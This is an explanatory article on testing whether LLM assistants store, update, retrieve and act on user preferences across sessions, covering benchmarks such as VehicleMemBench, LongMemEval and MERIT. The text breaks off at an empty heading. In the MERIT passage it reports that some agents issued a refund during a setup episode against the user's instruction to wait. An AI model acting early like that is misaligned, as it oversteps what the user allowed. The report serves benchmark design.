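# Evaluating persistent memory in LLM assistants: are stored user preferences retrieved and used?

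## What persistent memory is and what a test of it has to show

Persistent memory is the part of an AI assistant that carries information about a user from one conversation to the next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models (LLMs), programs that generate text in response to the text they receive. These models retain nothing from a conversation after it ends, so developers attach a store of notes that the model can write to and read from. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a product post of June 2026, ChatGPT gained such a store in April 2024, and the company has since redesigned it twice, partly because old notes went stale. Something the user said weeks ago should change what the assistant does today. A test has to show how often that happens and, when it doesn't, what went wrong.

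### Why a model starts each conversation from nothing

An LLM's output depends on its weights, which are numbers fixed by training, and on the text in the current request. Chatting with a model doesn't change its weights. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request as "independent and stateless". A chat seems continuous only because the application resends the earlier messages with each new one. OpenAI's servers can do the resending, but the developer still pays for the old text as input. One continuous conversation is called a session. A new session starts with an empty transcript, so nothing from the old one reaches the model.

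An application can resend everything a user has ever said only while it fits in the context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a request's input and output can total. GPT-4o's window holds 128,000 tokens, and some later models' windows hold more than a million. Years of daily use can exceed either limit, and long before then the developer is paying for the model to process the whole history to answer a question about one sentence.

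### A store outside the model, and four operations on it

A memory store is the set of records about a user that a system keeps outside the model and carries from one session to the next. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) expresses this as y = f_θ(φ(o, s) ⊕ ψ(M; q)), where o is the current input, s is any other state the system tracks, M is the store, and ψ(M; q) is what a search of the store with the query q returns. The symbol ⊕ means that the search results are joined to the rest of the input, usually by pasting them into the prompt. The weights θ do not change, so even an accurate record affects the model's behaviour only if a search returns it and its text enters the model's input.

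Memory tools are functions a model calls to add, update, delete and retrieve records. *Agentic Memory* (2026), which trains a model to use them, defines updating as changing an existing entry when new information supersedes or refines it, deleting as removing entries that are obsolete or wrong, and retrieving as fetching entries whose meaning resembles the query. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents a version in which the store is a directory of text files. Claude requests an operation and the developer's application carries it out. The documentation's example of an update replaces "Favorite color: blue" with "Favorite color: green". This version has no search by meaning, so the model lists the directory and opens the files that look relevant.

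Not every product relies on tool calls during a chat. ChatGPT's 2024 version saved a note when the user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember something, while later versions run a background process over past conversations. All of these systems also leave things out on purpose. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that memory does not retain every detail, and Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says that Claude by default stores nothing about health, religion or politics. If a tester plants a gluten allergy in the history and finds no record of it, the system may have omitted it by policy rather than by mistake.

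Errors in a memory store also persist. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading, in which the store's next state depends on its current state, the new message and what the model did. One bad write can therefore distort many later steps.

### From a stated preference to an action

Gary, an invented driver, has a car assistant with a memory store. On day 2 he asks for a blue instrument panel at night. On day 9 he changes the night colour to white. On day 31 he says "set the panel for tonight's drive". A dialogue day is all the conversation dated to one day. Gary's earlier panel requests fall on two dialogue days, and the others contain a good deal of unrelated talk. On day 31 the assistant should make the panel white, although the request mentions no colour and doesn't hint that an earlier conversation matters.

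This takes five successive steps. The last is performed by the backbone model, the language model that reads the retrieved memories and answers or acts.

| Link | What should happen for Gary | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | He asks for blue on day 2 and white on day 9 | The test's author leaves the change out of the dialogue, or words it ambiguously |
| Stored | The store gains a record of a blue panel at night | No record, or a record without "at night" |
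| Kept current | After day 9 the record reads white | Blue survives, alone or beside white |
| Retrieved | The search on day 31 returns the white record | The search returns nothing, or the old blue record |
| Acted on | The assistant sets the panel to white | The white record is in the input, and the assistant leaves the panel alone or asks Gary for a colour |

### Why one score cannot locate the fault

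If the panel turns blue on day 31, a test that checks only the final colour registers a failure, but the old colour could have survived at almost any point in the chain. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls such failures silent because the records look well formed, the answer reads fluently and nothing raises an error. In one of its examples, the smallest Qwen-3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, overwrote a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking, while the 8-billion-parameter version kept the car fact. *MemFail* (2026) describes a case in which the information was stored correctly but the search failed. The history showed that a woman named Amara writes postcards to her childhood teacher only from her hometown. Asked whether she would write from a distant resort, the system retrieved a vaguer record about "certain visits to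 places" and answered maybe instead of no.

Commercial assistants have scored poorly on memory tests for different reasons. In *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025), annotators typed short histories of three to six sessions into ChatGPT and Coze, a rival assistant platform, in August 2024 and then asked 97 questions. GPT-4o answered 92% correctly when it could read the whole history in its prompt. ChatGPT, running the same model through its memory feature, reached 58%, and Coze 33%. The researchers found that ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the chat went on, whereas Coze often failed to record facts that the user had mentioned indirectly. Both products have changed a great deal since then, so the percentages are of historical interest. The different causes of failure are more useful to know, and the percentages alone would not have revealed them.

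A little arithmetic makes the same point. Leave lucky guesses aside, and the share of requests that end well is a product:

P(success) = P(stored) × P(current, given stored) × P(retrieved, given stored and current) × P(acted on, given all of these)

A system that gets each of these four links right 90% of the time succeeds in 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of cases. A system that is perfect at three links and gets the other right 66% of the time has the same total, but it needs one large repair instead of four modest ones. Lucky guesses can also inflate the total. If Gary's panel is already white from the factory, an assistant with no memory passes his test.

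To find which stage fails, a test can intervene on one link at a time. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) gave the reading model the correct stored passages, so that search could not fail. When the store kept passages of the original text, accuracy rose from 0.53–0.56 to 0.88–0.95, and failed retrieval accounted for 81% of the average loss. When the store held model-written notes, retrieval within the notes accounted for only 6%. Better search would therefore recover most of the loss in the first design but little in the second. According to the paper, these comparisons identify the likely stage of failure but do not fully prove the cause.

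Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VehicleMemBench*, isolate the last step, using the memory, by placing the correct information ("gold memory") directly in the model's input in a simulated car. With gold memory, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview left the car in exactly the right state in 90.6% of tasks, compared with 64.8% when it relied on a running summary of the history. The weaker GLM-4.7-Flash scored 55.4% and 24.2%, so it failed nearly half the tasks even with perfect memory. The paper divides the lower figure by the higher one to get a memory score, about 0.72 for Gemini and 0.44 for GLM. This score removes much of the effect of a model's general difficulty with the car's controls, but it doesn't separate failures in storing, updating and retrieving.

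Sorting the failures afterwards takes less work, but papers define the labels differently. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) uses an LLM judge (a language model that marks answers) to sort wrong answers into retrieval failures, utilisation failures and answers that contradict the retrieved memories. It counts a memory that was never stored as a retrieval failure. *We Are What We Remember* (2026) uses the label "recall miss" only for a memory that is in the store but does not reach the model's final input. If Gary's record were missing from the store, it would be a retrieval failure under the first scheme but not a recall miss under the second, so the two papers' percentages are not comparable. Automatic sorting also makes mistakes. In the experiments of Mao and colleagues, an LLM judge that read the system's traces identified the right stage 73.1%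 of the time, and a method that inspects the model's internal activity did so 76.2% of the time.

### Two phases, and the difference from a long-context test

The standard test has two phases. In the write phase, the tester feeds the dialogue history to the system in date order, and the system builds its store. In the query phase, the assistant uses the finished store to carry out new requests. Chen and colleagues use this design, with histories that average more than 80 events and ten requests for each history. Every request starts from a car with known settings. The model searches the store and operates the simulated devices, and a program then compares the resulting settings with the correct ones. For Gary's request, such a program would check whether the panel's colour field is set to white.

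Memory tests on ordinary text work in much the same way. Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, cut long documents and dialogues into chunks, send each chunk as a user message with an instruction to memorise it, and ask questions only after the last chunk. Feeding in a million tokens to get a single answer is wasteful, so they attach many questions to each history, in one case 300 questions to five histories. But one mistake in the write phase can spoil dozens of answers, so 300 such questions provide less independent evidence than 300 separate tests would.

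A long-context test, by contrast, puts the whole document and the question into one request. *BudgetBench* (2026) observes that such benchmarks measure how well a model handles a given long input, which doesn't show how well a memory strategy chooses what to keep. The survey *Learning to Remember* (2026) similarly excludes long-context methods unless they deal with persistence, updating or later use. The two kinds of test differ mostly in the order of events. A model that sees Gary's request and his entire history together can search that history for anything about the panel. A memory system has to decide on day 2 that a colour is worth recording, twenty-nine days before anyone asks about it.

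The evidence is mixed on whether a store does better than a long context window. Du concludes that "long context is not memory", citing the MemoryArena benchmark, where replacing an active memory with a long context cut task completion from over 80% to roughly 45%. In tests by Hu and colleagues, however, GPT-4o-mini scored 42 overall with no store, keeping only the most recent 128,000 tokens, while two memory systems running on the same model, MemGPT and Mem0, scored 28 and 21. These models are old now, but if the history fits in the window, the tester should still run the model on the plain transcript as well. A store that cannot beat that run has not been shown to improve accuracy.

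### From recalling facts to acting on preferences

The two benchmarks that most later work starts from appeared in 2024. Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, introduced LoCoMo at a time when comparable tests stopped at five sessions. They gave pairs of LLM-driven characters a personality and a timeline of life events each, let them talk over as many as 32 sessions, and had human annotators correct the results. The project page, Snap Research's *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, lists five types of question: single-hop (one passage holds the answer), multi-hop (several passages combine), temporal, commonsense or world knowledge, and adversarial, which try to lure the model into an answer the dialogue does not support. The version now in general use has ten conversations and 1,986 questions, of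 which *LycheeMemory V2* (2026), following common practice, scores 1,540 after dropping the adversarial ones. By the count in *AMA* (2026), 841 of those 1,540 are single-hop, so a LoCoMo score is largely a measure of finding one fact. LongMemEval, by Wu and colleagues, replaced the two friends chatting with a user and an assistant. Its 500 questions concern details that users let slip while asking for something else, such as a new car that comes up in a request about insurance. The researchers bury these sessions among unrelated ones, in histories of about 115,000 or 1.5 million tokens. There are seven question types:

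| LongMemEval question type | Example |
|---|---|
| Single-session, user | How long is the user's commute? |
| Single-session, assistant | Which restaurant in Rome did the assistant recommend? |
| Single-session, preference | Suggest camera accessories, for a user known to own Sony equipment |
| Multi-session | How many musical instruments does the user own, counting across several chats? |
| Knowledge update | Where was the latest family trip, after an earlier one to Hawaii? |
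| Temporal reasoning | How many months since the last museum visit with a friend? |
| Abstention | How many fish are in a tank the user never mentioned? |

Only one of the seven types concerns a preference, and it requires the assistant only to write a reply. Work in 2025 and 2026 began to test whether assistants can handle changing information and act on what they remember. Hu and colleagues added a test of selective forgetting, in which a later fact contradicts an earlier one and the system must use the later one. When a question required several such facts together, no system in their main comparison got more than 28% right. In MemoryArena, as Du describes it, later tasks depend on what the agent learned in earlier ones, and models with near-perfect LoCoMo scores fell to 40–60%. Chen and colleagues built their benchmark around preferences that shift, conflict between passengers and result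 in a change to the car. LongMemEval also has a successor, which *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes as testing what an agent has learned about websites and their recurring faults. OpenAI separately measures whether ChatGPT recalls facts, follows preferences and stays current. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the 2026 results as 82.8%, 71.3% and 75.1%, up from 67.9%, 55.3% and 52.2% a year earlier. Following preferences now has the lowest score of the three, although the tests use different prompts and the 11.5-point gap to recall may partly reflect harder questions.

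## Building the dialogue history and the test tasks

To mark Gary's panel right or wrong on day 31, a tester has to know what Gary wanted that day. Real conversations often don't show this, because people change their minds without saying so. Many benchmark developers therefore invent the user. They write down what the user prefers and when that changes, have language models turn this script into conversation, and use the script as the answer key. This makes long histories easy to produce, but the generated dialogue may depart from the script, or the test request may reveal the answer.

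### From three invented people to a target state

To create the characters for VehicleMemBench, published in March 2026, Chen and colleagues drew 100 random groups of three from Persona-Hub, a public collection of short character descriptions. They used groups because several people often share a car. An LLM filled in each person's age, job, tastes, travel habits and preferred cabin settings. Human reviewers checked the groups for near-identical characters, repetitive hobbies and harmful stereotypes, and kept the 50 most distinct.

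Next, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview wrote event chains for each group. An event chain is a dated series of events about one set of preferences, such as Gary's choice of a blue panel and his later switch to white. The prompt required that no single event reveal the answer, and that every chain about the car end with a request that has exactly one correct result. Chen and colleagues then sorted the events of all thirty chains in a group by date, so Gary's two remarks about the panel would be days apart, with other people's events in between.

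GPT-4.1 turned the sorted list into dialogue one event at a time, working from a summary of earlier events and the user's preferences so far. Chen and colleagues used a second model for this step to vary the style and avoid artefacts from relying on a single LLM. This is only a partial precaution, because Gemini-3-Pro-Preview wrote both the chains and the reference answers. It also ranked first among the tested models. It may be the strongest of them, but the design can't rule out that its own writing was easier for it to process.

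The prompt allows only the car's occupants to speak in these dialogues, not an assistant. A preference must come up as an aside, a complaint or a request to another passenger, never as a voice command. For example, Gary might tell a passenger that blue bothers his eyes at night, instead of telling the car to make the panel white. The memory system would have to pick up his preference from a conversation it took no part in.

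In the last stage, an LLM wrote a request for each car-related chain, along with the tool calls that would fulfil it. Chen and colleagues ran these calls in a simulated car with 23 kinds of device and 111 callable functions. The resulting settings count as the correct answer, even if an assistant reaches them through a different sequence of calls.

The finished benchmark has 50 groups, 150 personas and 500 requests. An average history contains 82 events in 2,690 lines, or about 93,000 tokens. A typical history therefore fits in a 128,000-token context window, which makes the plain-transcript comparison possible. An average request has only 38 tokens and arrives after a delay of 23 days. Navigation and seats account for 36% of the requests, so a system that handles those two badly will score lower than its general memory ability would warrant.

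### Five kinds of preference change

Chen and colleagues sort the car-related chains into five kinds by what makes the current preference hard to find. All five come under the heading of preference evolution, though only the last two involve someone revising a preference. The examples below are invented, with Nora as a second person in Gary's car.

| Kind | Example | What the assistant has to do | Requests |
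|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict between users | Gary wants the driver's seat heated, and Nora, who also drives, wants it off | Work out whose preference applies on this trip | 149 |
| Condition | Gary wants the navigation voice muted only when his daughter is in the car | Check whether the condition holds now | 102 |
| Indirect reference | Gary calls dim amber light and quiet music his "calming atmosphere", and later asks for that | Connect the nickname to the settings | 97 |
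| Shift | Gary moves from a blue panel to a white one | Use the latest preference | 90 |
| Correction | Nora says Gary likes the cabin at 24°C, and he replies that it was always 22°C | Drop the wrong record and use the right one | 62 |

Shift and correction look alike, but they differ in what should happen to the old record. After a shift, blue is still true of the past, and a store may keep it with a date. A correction means 24°C was never true, so the store should delete the record. The benchmark checks only the final state of the car, so a system that keeps the false record but uses the newer one still passes. The correction category is also small. Each request accounts for 1.6 percentage points of its score, so gaps of a few points between systems there mean little.

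A real preference can belong to more than one kind. Gary's preference for a white panel is a shift, and because it applies only at night, it is also a condition. If a tester assigns each chain to a single kind, some failures counted under one kind will probably come from another.

### What surrounds the preferences

Ten of the thirty chains in each history concern the car and lead to a request. The other twenty are about the occupants' lives, and the prompt required at least 40 lines of dialogue for each unrelated event. Because of these unrelated chains, a system has to choose what to record, and its search can return the wrong material. Their weakness as distractors is that they differ in topic from the target material, so a memory system instructed to record only car settings can discard them all. This matters for the later comparison between scenario-specific and general-purpose memory.

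Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) criticise this way of building histories more broadly in *PERMA*. They argue that scattering preference statements among unrelated conversations turns the test into a needle-in-a-haystack search, whereas real preferences emerge gradually and depend on one another. *PERMA* uses two types of events, one in which a preference first appears and one in which a later session refines it. The base set covers ten users, about 800 events and more than twenty topics.

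They also put noise inside the relevant sessions. A user may leave out a key detail, change the subject and come back, contradict an earlier wish, switch languages or use slang. Separately, they reword users' messages to match the style of users in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The same base events exist in clean and noisy versions, so a tester can run both and attribute the difference in results to the noise. The restyled version doesn't allow this because it has 1,388 events, compared with 808 in the base set, so it differs in length as well as wording.

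### How openly the user states a preference

A history also fixes how hard the preference is to notice in the first place. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, varied this on purpose. They took 1,000 preferences from 50 personas and wrote each into three versions of the same history:

- Explicit: the user states it as the subject of the conversation, for instance that pollen gives them hay fever every spring.
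- Incidental: it surfaces while the user wants something else. The user asks for help polishing an email, and the email mentions sneezing and a meeting at a tea house instead of the park.
- Inferential: nobody ever states it, but the conversation revolves around it. The user describes watery eyes on windy days among the blossoms and asks for tablets that won't cause drowsiness.

The surrounding conversations and the test questions stay the same across the three versions, so any difference in scores should come from the wording of the preference. The table gives the share of direct questions (such as whether the user has any seasonal allergies) that each system answered correctly.

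| System | Explicit | Incidental | Inferential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, whole history in the prompt | 83.7% | 9.1% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o, whole history in the prompt | 99.0% | 37.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash, whole history in the prompt | 99.5% | 56.1% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, whole history in the prompt | 99.3% | 49.0% | 80.4% |
| Mem0, a memory system, with GPT-4o-mini | 97.7% | 30.9% | 52.3% |

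Four of these five systems would look nearly perfect on a benchmark made only of explicit statements, but they miss between 44% and 69% of incidental preferences. The first four systems had the entire history in context, about 30,000 tokens on average, so storage and search cannot explain their misses. They failed to connect the sneezing in the email with an allergy, and a memory system has to make the same connection when it writes the record.

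Unstated preferences were easier to recall than incidental ones, probably because an inferential conversation stays on the subject throughout, while an incidental one mentions it in passing. Some of the gap may also come from how the text was produced, since Feng and colleagues took the incidental conversations from an existing dataset and generated the inferential ones themselves.

Other scales of explicitness define their labels differently. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) introduces RealPref, a benchmark that includes preferences expressed through explicit mention during a discussion, "implicit stylistic expression" (a rhetorical question, a metaphor or an emotional outburst), and feedback on experiences over several sessions. According to the paper, PrefEval, an earlier benchmark, counts as implicit some cases in which the user openly reveals the preference. Scores for "implicit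 preferences" on the two benchmarks may therefore measure different things. VehicleMemBench, which uses asides between passengers, falls somewhere between explicit and incidental. It doesn't vary the level of explicitness, so its scores can't show how much the wording lowers performance.

### Checking the script against the dialogue

An LLM can introduce an error each time it rewrites the script. Chen and colleagues had three annotators check for errors and accepted an item only when all three agreed.

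| What they checked | Items | Faulty | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events as they appear in the dialogue | 500 | 83 (16.6%) | The dialogue gives Alice's action to Bob, or says brightness "level 5" where the script says only "maximum" |
| Requests | 500 | 42 (8.4%) | The request refers to a bag that nobody mentioned |
| Reference answers | 500 | 62 (12.4%) | The answer sets 24°C instead of 22°C, or mutes the navigation and forgets the jazz |

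The annotators repaired all the faults they found. Without those repairs, a flawless assistant would have disagreed with the wrong answer keys and lost up to 12 points, which is more than the gap between many of the tested models. Generated benchmarks published without a human check probably contain errors at a similar rate.

The repair may also be incomplete. The annotators checked all 500 requests and answers, but the paper lists only 500 of the roughly 4,100 events in the histories as examined. If nobody checked the rest and they had the same error rate, about 600 faulty events remain. Many would be in the irrelevant chains, where they do little harm, but an error in a car-related event could make the right answer impossible to find.

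Automatic checks can catch some faults before people review the data. In *AMemGym*, Cheng, Ru and colleagues (2026) gave each generated user message to a model and asked it to name the user's circumstances from the message alone. If the model guessed wrong, they had the message rewritten until the circumstances were clear. Human annotators later rated how well 200 of these messages conveyed the intended facts, and the average score was 99.1%. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the 16.6% error rate in VehicleMemBench, where the annotators compared whole dialogues with events. Still, a check of this kind takes little enough effort to include in any pipeline.

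### Making sure the answer cannot be guessed

The fact being tested must appear in the history but not in the request. The most direct check is a no-memory run, in which the model receives the requests with no history and no store. In VehicleMemBench, models left the car in the right state in 9% to 19% of such runs, probably because they sometimes guessed a sensible default that matched the user's preference. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to random guessing, but a random choice among 111 functions and their settings would almost never produce an exact match. A score of 60% on this benchmark therefore includes some requests that needed no memory. Feng and colleagues ran the same check on their recall questions, and all four models scored below 3%.

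*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) presents MERIT, a benchmark that gives an agent linked tasks in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In a "plant" episode, the user and the agent settle a fact, such as the amount of a partial refund, and the user tells the agent not to act on it yet. A later episode may revise the amount. In a "probe" episode, the agent has to issue the refund, but the request doesn't include the amount. When the tasks are generated, a program checks that the correct value appears neither in the probe's input nor in the starting database, and that no other fact in the series has the same value. Without memory, the agent completed none of the dependent tasks in any of the nine combinations of domain and difficulty. It completed 83% to 100% of the control tasks, which needed no memory, so it failed the dependent tasks because it lacked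 the fact, not because they were too hard.

This check missed one leak. Some agents issued the refund during the plant episode, against instructions, so the refund was already in the database when the probe began and the agent appeared to have succeeded. Mishra and Mishra now use delta scoring, which counts a success only if the condition changes from unmet to met during the probe. Across 9,940 episodes, 22 probes began with the condition already met, and all 22 count as failures. In Gary's case, the tester has to make sure the car's panel isn't white when the test starts, because otherwise no assistant can pass.

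A model can also get the answer from its training data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built MemPABench, the benchmark in *Why Bother Me Again?*, around four characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, because the transcripts contain many scenes of people reacting to help. Each character has 28 preferences about how an assistant should behave, such as how long its replies should be and whether it may act before asking. A model trained on text about the shows could predict some of these without any memory, so the researchers replaced the names of people, workplaces and places, but kept each character's personality and manner of speaking.

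They then tested whether the disguise worked by asking four models to predict all 28 settings. With the character's name and original profile, the models were right 53.2% of the time. With the disguised profile they were right 46.4% of the time, and with no information 46.2%. Pure chance gives 45.2%, because ten of the fourteen kinds of preference have two possible settings and the other four have three:

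(10 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/3) / 14 ≈ 0.452

A leak of eight points is nearly as large as the gain from the best memory system that Li and colleagues tested. The calculation also shows a drawback of multiple-choice tasks. A system that has no memory of the user scores 45% here, so only the range above that measures memory.

The wording of a task can still steer the assistant towards the preferred behaviour. Li and colleagues accept a task only if every possible setting would be workable and reasonable, the user's messages don't hint at a particular one, the settings lead to visibly different behaviour, and the user has a natural response to each. By this standard, "set the panel for tonight's drive" is a good request only if the panel can show several colours and none is the obvious choice for driving at night.

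### Replaying a transcript or holding the conversation

In VehicleMemBench, every system processes the same finished text. Cheng and colleagues object to this practice because, in real use, the conversation depends partly on the assistant. One assistant might ask Gary whether he wants the white panel only at night, and another might just confirm the change. With a replayed transcript, the tested assistant has to remember a conversation that some other assistant steered. An on-policy history avoids this by having the tested assistant talk to a simulated user, usually another LLM, and build its store from that conversation. The objection applies less to VehicleMemBench than to most benchmarks, since no assistant speaks in its histories.

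If every system has a different conversation, though, some may receive more of the relevant facts than others. Three benchmarks handle this problem in different ways.

AMemGym starts with the questions the user will ask, identifies the personal circumstances on which a good answer depends, and plans how these change over ten periods. An LLM writes a different correct answer for each combination of circumstances, and AMemGym keeps the answer only if a second model call can tell which combination it was written for. Each session opens with a fixed line that conveys the relevant facts. After that, the simulated user talks freely but may not reveal anything else that the test tracks. Every assistant therefore receives the same facts in the same words, but the conversation loses part of its interactivity because no assistant can learn more of these facts by asking a good question. The dialogues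 run from about 60,000 to 140,000 tokens depending on the model, and an assistant that writes longer replies has to find the facts among more of its own text.

DynaMem-Bench, from *EvalMem* (2026), is less strict. Its developers plan the user's changing circumstances in advance and list the facts that must come up in each session. Every system receives the same opening line. The simulated user then reveals the remaining facts as the conversation allows, while a tracker records which ones have come up. Near the end of the session, the simulated user states any that are still missing. Every system therefore receives the same facts, but the wording can vary. However, a fact stated at the end is probably plainer than one that came up earlier in the conversation, so an assistant that steers the conversation badly may receive easier material.

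MemPABench needs live conversation more than the other two because its users reveal how they want to be helped only by reacting to what the assistant does. When one assistant sent a text message without asking, the simulated user replied that "anything going out to someone else needs to be run past me first." An assistant that asked first would never hear this complaint. The simulated user must therefore approve or correct the assistant's behaviour in either case, so that the evidence stays comparable, but may not name the preference. Rule-based checks blocked 43 messages before the assistant saw them, and a later audit of the delivered messages found no leaks.

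Each of the four users has 99 sessions covering four months of work and private life. Ninety-four are live. In each of the other five, an unwelcome result leads the user to change one preference. For example, the assistant handles three errands in a single reply, a cheap flight goes unbooked, and the user asks it to take one item at a time from then on. Li and colleagues wrote these five sessions in advance and replay them word for word, so every system gets the same change at the same point.

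| Benchmark | The same for every system | Model playing the user | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| VehicleMemBench | The entire history | None | 50 histories, 500 requests |
| AMemGym, base version | Opening lines, planned circumstances, questions | GPT-4.1 | 20 users, 200 questions, each asked at 11 points in time |
| DynaMem-Bench | First line, required facts, questions | GPT-4o | 10 users, 962 questions |
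| MemPABench | Session tasks, preferences, five scripted changes per user | Gemini-3.8-Flash | 4 users, 112 preferences |

Of these four groups, only Cheng and colleagues report a direct comparison of the two methods. They tested ten memory set-ups in live conversation and then on conversations that GPT-4.1 had held. They scored memory on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is the model's result when given the correct facts. The set-up that ranked first in live conversation, with 0.291, ranked fourth on the replayed text, with 0.253. Another dropped from fourth to seventh. The eight language models tested without a separate memory store mostly kept their order, although Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 0.269 to 0.204.

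They conclude that replayed transcripts can mislead developers who are choosing a configuration. The results support a weaker version of that claim. Most of the set-ups score within a few hundredths of each other, and with only 20 users, differences this small could be partly due to chance. The replayed results also broadly matched the live ones, since the three best set-ups in live conversation were all among the top four on the transcripts.

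Simulating the user in live conversations is inexpensive, but running the conversations takes a long time. Cheng and colleagues put the cost of simulating each user with GPT-4.1 at $0.17, compared with about $13 for running GPT-4.1 as the tested assistant. A live session in MemPABench takes 10 to 20 minutes, and the sessions have to run in order, so one user's 94 live sessions take 16 to 31 hours for each combination of model and memory system. Developers also can't proofread a live history before the test. They can only check samples and filter messages as they appear, whereas Chen and colleagues' repairs to 83 faulty events corrected their benchmark for everyone who uses it.

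A fixed transcript is better than live conversation for comparing two memory stores behind the same backbone model, because any difference in the scores then comes from the stores. But it can't test preferences that the user shows only by reacting to the assistant. A tester with limited time could rank all the candidates on a fixed transcript and rerun the best few in live conversation.

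## Filling the memory day by day with write, update, remove and search tools

On day 31 the assistant reads the memory system's records, not the transcript. The contents of those records depend on the system's tools and on how the tester feeds in the dialogue.

### The write phase as a procedure

For each history, the tester does the following:

1. Start with an empty store, so that nothing carries over from another group of users.
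2. Split the history by dialogue day and sort the days by date.
3. Give the system one day's dialogue and access to its current store, but no later days and no test requests.
4. Let the system change the store, and log every call with its arguments and result.
5. Save a copy of the store, then continue with the next day.

The memory starts empty (M₀ = ∅), and each day's dialogue D_d updates it to M_d = Write(M_{d−1}, D_d). The order matters because each store builds on the one before. If day 9 went in before day 2, the final memory would wrongly list Gary's panel as blue.

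Chen and colleagues split their histories by day for every memory system they tested, and fed the days to each general-purpose system through that system's API. An event in their histories averages about 1,100 tokens, so most steps involve only a few pages of conversation.

The log should record more than the names of the calls. In *SelfMem* (2026), a system that builds its memory through repeated tool calls, each write records its target, content, rationale and metadata. A rationale helps the tester understand an odd record, although the reason a model gives is not always what caused the call. When the tester later scores the store, the daily copies show on which day a record went wrong.

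### Gary's preferences in a key-value store

One of the two memory designs that Chen and colleagues wrote for the car is a key-value store, a list of named entries such as `Gary_night_panel_color = white`. Each day the model receives the existing keys, without their values, and that day's conversation. It has three tools:

- `memory_search(key)` looks up existing entries.
- `memory_add(key, value)` creates an entry, or overwrites the value if the key already exists.
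- `memory_remove(key)` deletes an entry.

The prompt tells the model to record only preferences about the car and directly relevant context, to begin each key with the user's name, and to keep each value under 50 characters. If nobody mentions the car, the model should do nothing. The trace below is an invented example using these tools.

| Day | Talk in the car | Calls | Store at the end of the day |
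|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nora describes a job interview | None | Empty |
| 2 | Gary wants the panel blue at night | `memory_search("panel")` finds nothing; `memory_add("Gary_night_panel_color", "blue")` | Night panel: blue |
| 5 | Gary wants the navigation voice muted when his daughter is in the car | `memory_search("navigation")` finds nothing; `memory_add("Gary_navigation_voice_with_daughter", "muted")` | Night panel: blue. Voice with daughter: muted |
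| 9 | Gary tells Nora that blue bothers his eyes at night and white is better | `memory_search("Gary_night_panel_color")` returns blue; `memory_add("Gary_night_panel_color", "white")` | Night panel: white. Voice with daughter: muted |
| 14 | Gary says his daughter no longer minds the voice, so the rule can go | `memory_search("navigation")` returns the entry; `memory_remove("Gary_navigation_voice_with_daughter")` | Night panel: white |

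The day 9 update works only because the model reused the exact key from day 2. If it had skipped the search and written `Gary_instrument_panel_color = white` instead, the store would hold a blue entry for the night and a white entry with no condition. This is an easy mistake to make, since the prompt by Chen and colleagues uses both key names as examples. On day 31, a search for "night" would find blue. A search for "panel" would find both entries, and because they have no dates, they would seem to mean white normally and blue at night. An assistant that reasoned correctly from them would therefore set the wrong colour.

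Other bad names cause errors that a single request may not reveal. If the model had used `Gary_instrument_panel_color` on both days, the panel would correctly turn white on day 31, but it would also wrongly turn white at noon. If the model had left out Gary's name, Nora's colour could overwrite his, and `memory_add` would still report success.

Bad naming is common when a model invents the keys. In *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026), a model with 4 billion parameters extracted facts from a stream and produced 346 distinct keys, when the correct number was 239. To fix this, the paper compares each new key with the existing ones by similarity of meaning, then asks a model whether the two closest names refer to the same thing. The check works better when the model sees only the names. It accepted 37 of 133 candidate merges that way, but only 2 of 135 when it also saw the values. That makes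 sense for Gary, because the values "blue" and "white" would make two similar key names look like different facts.

### Rewriting one summary every day

The other design by Chen and colleagues, recursive summarisation, has a single tool and no keys. Each day the model receives the whole memory text and the day's conversation. If the conversation contains new information about the car, the model calls `memory_update` with a complete new version of the text. Otherwise it makes no call, and the old text carries over. The final text may not exceed 2,000 words.

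For Gary, the text on day 2 would include his preference for a blue panel at night. On day 9 the model would resubmit the whole text with "white" in place of "blue", and on day 14 it would resubmit it without the sentence about the navigation voice. There are no keys that could fail to match, and the old preference is always in the model's context when it writes the new one.

The weakness is that each update has to copy the rest of the memory text. If the model drops Gary's panel while recording Nora's seat, the log shows one ordinary `memory_update` call, the same as for a deliberate removal. A tester therefore has to compare each day's text with the previous day's to find the loss. The word limit is a smaller concern because it probably almost never applied. The memory text in these runs averaged about 300 tokens with Gemini-3-Pro-Preview and 215 with Qwen3-Max.

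Repeated rewriting can also change the meaning of a memory. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) followed memories through several rounds of extraction and merging and found increasing errors about when an event happened and whether it was planned, uncertain or already real. In one example, a woman's plan to start an academy became a statement that she was building it. The paper cautions that other conditions also changed from round to round, so the trend does not prove that rewriting caused the errors. Testers can still check for specific changes of this kind, such as "Gary might try white" becoming "Gary prefers white".

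### Other sets of tools

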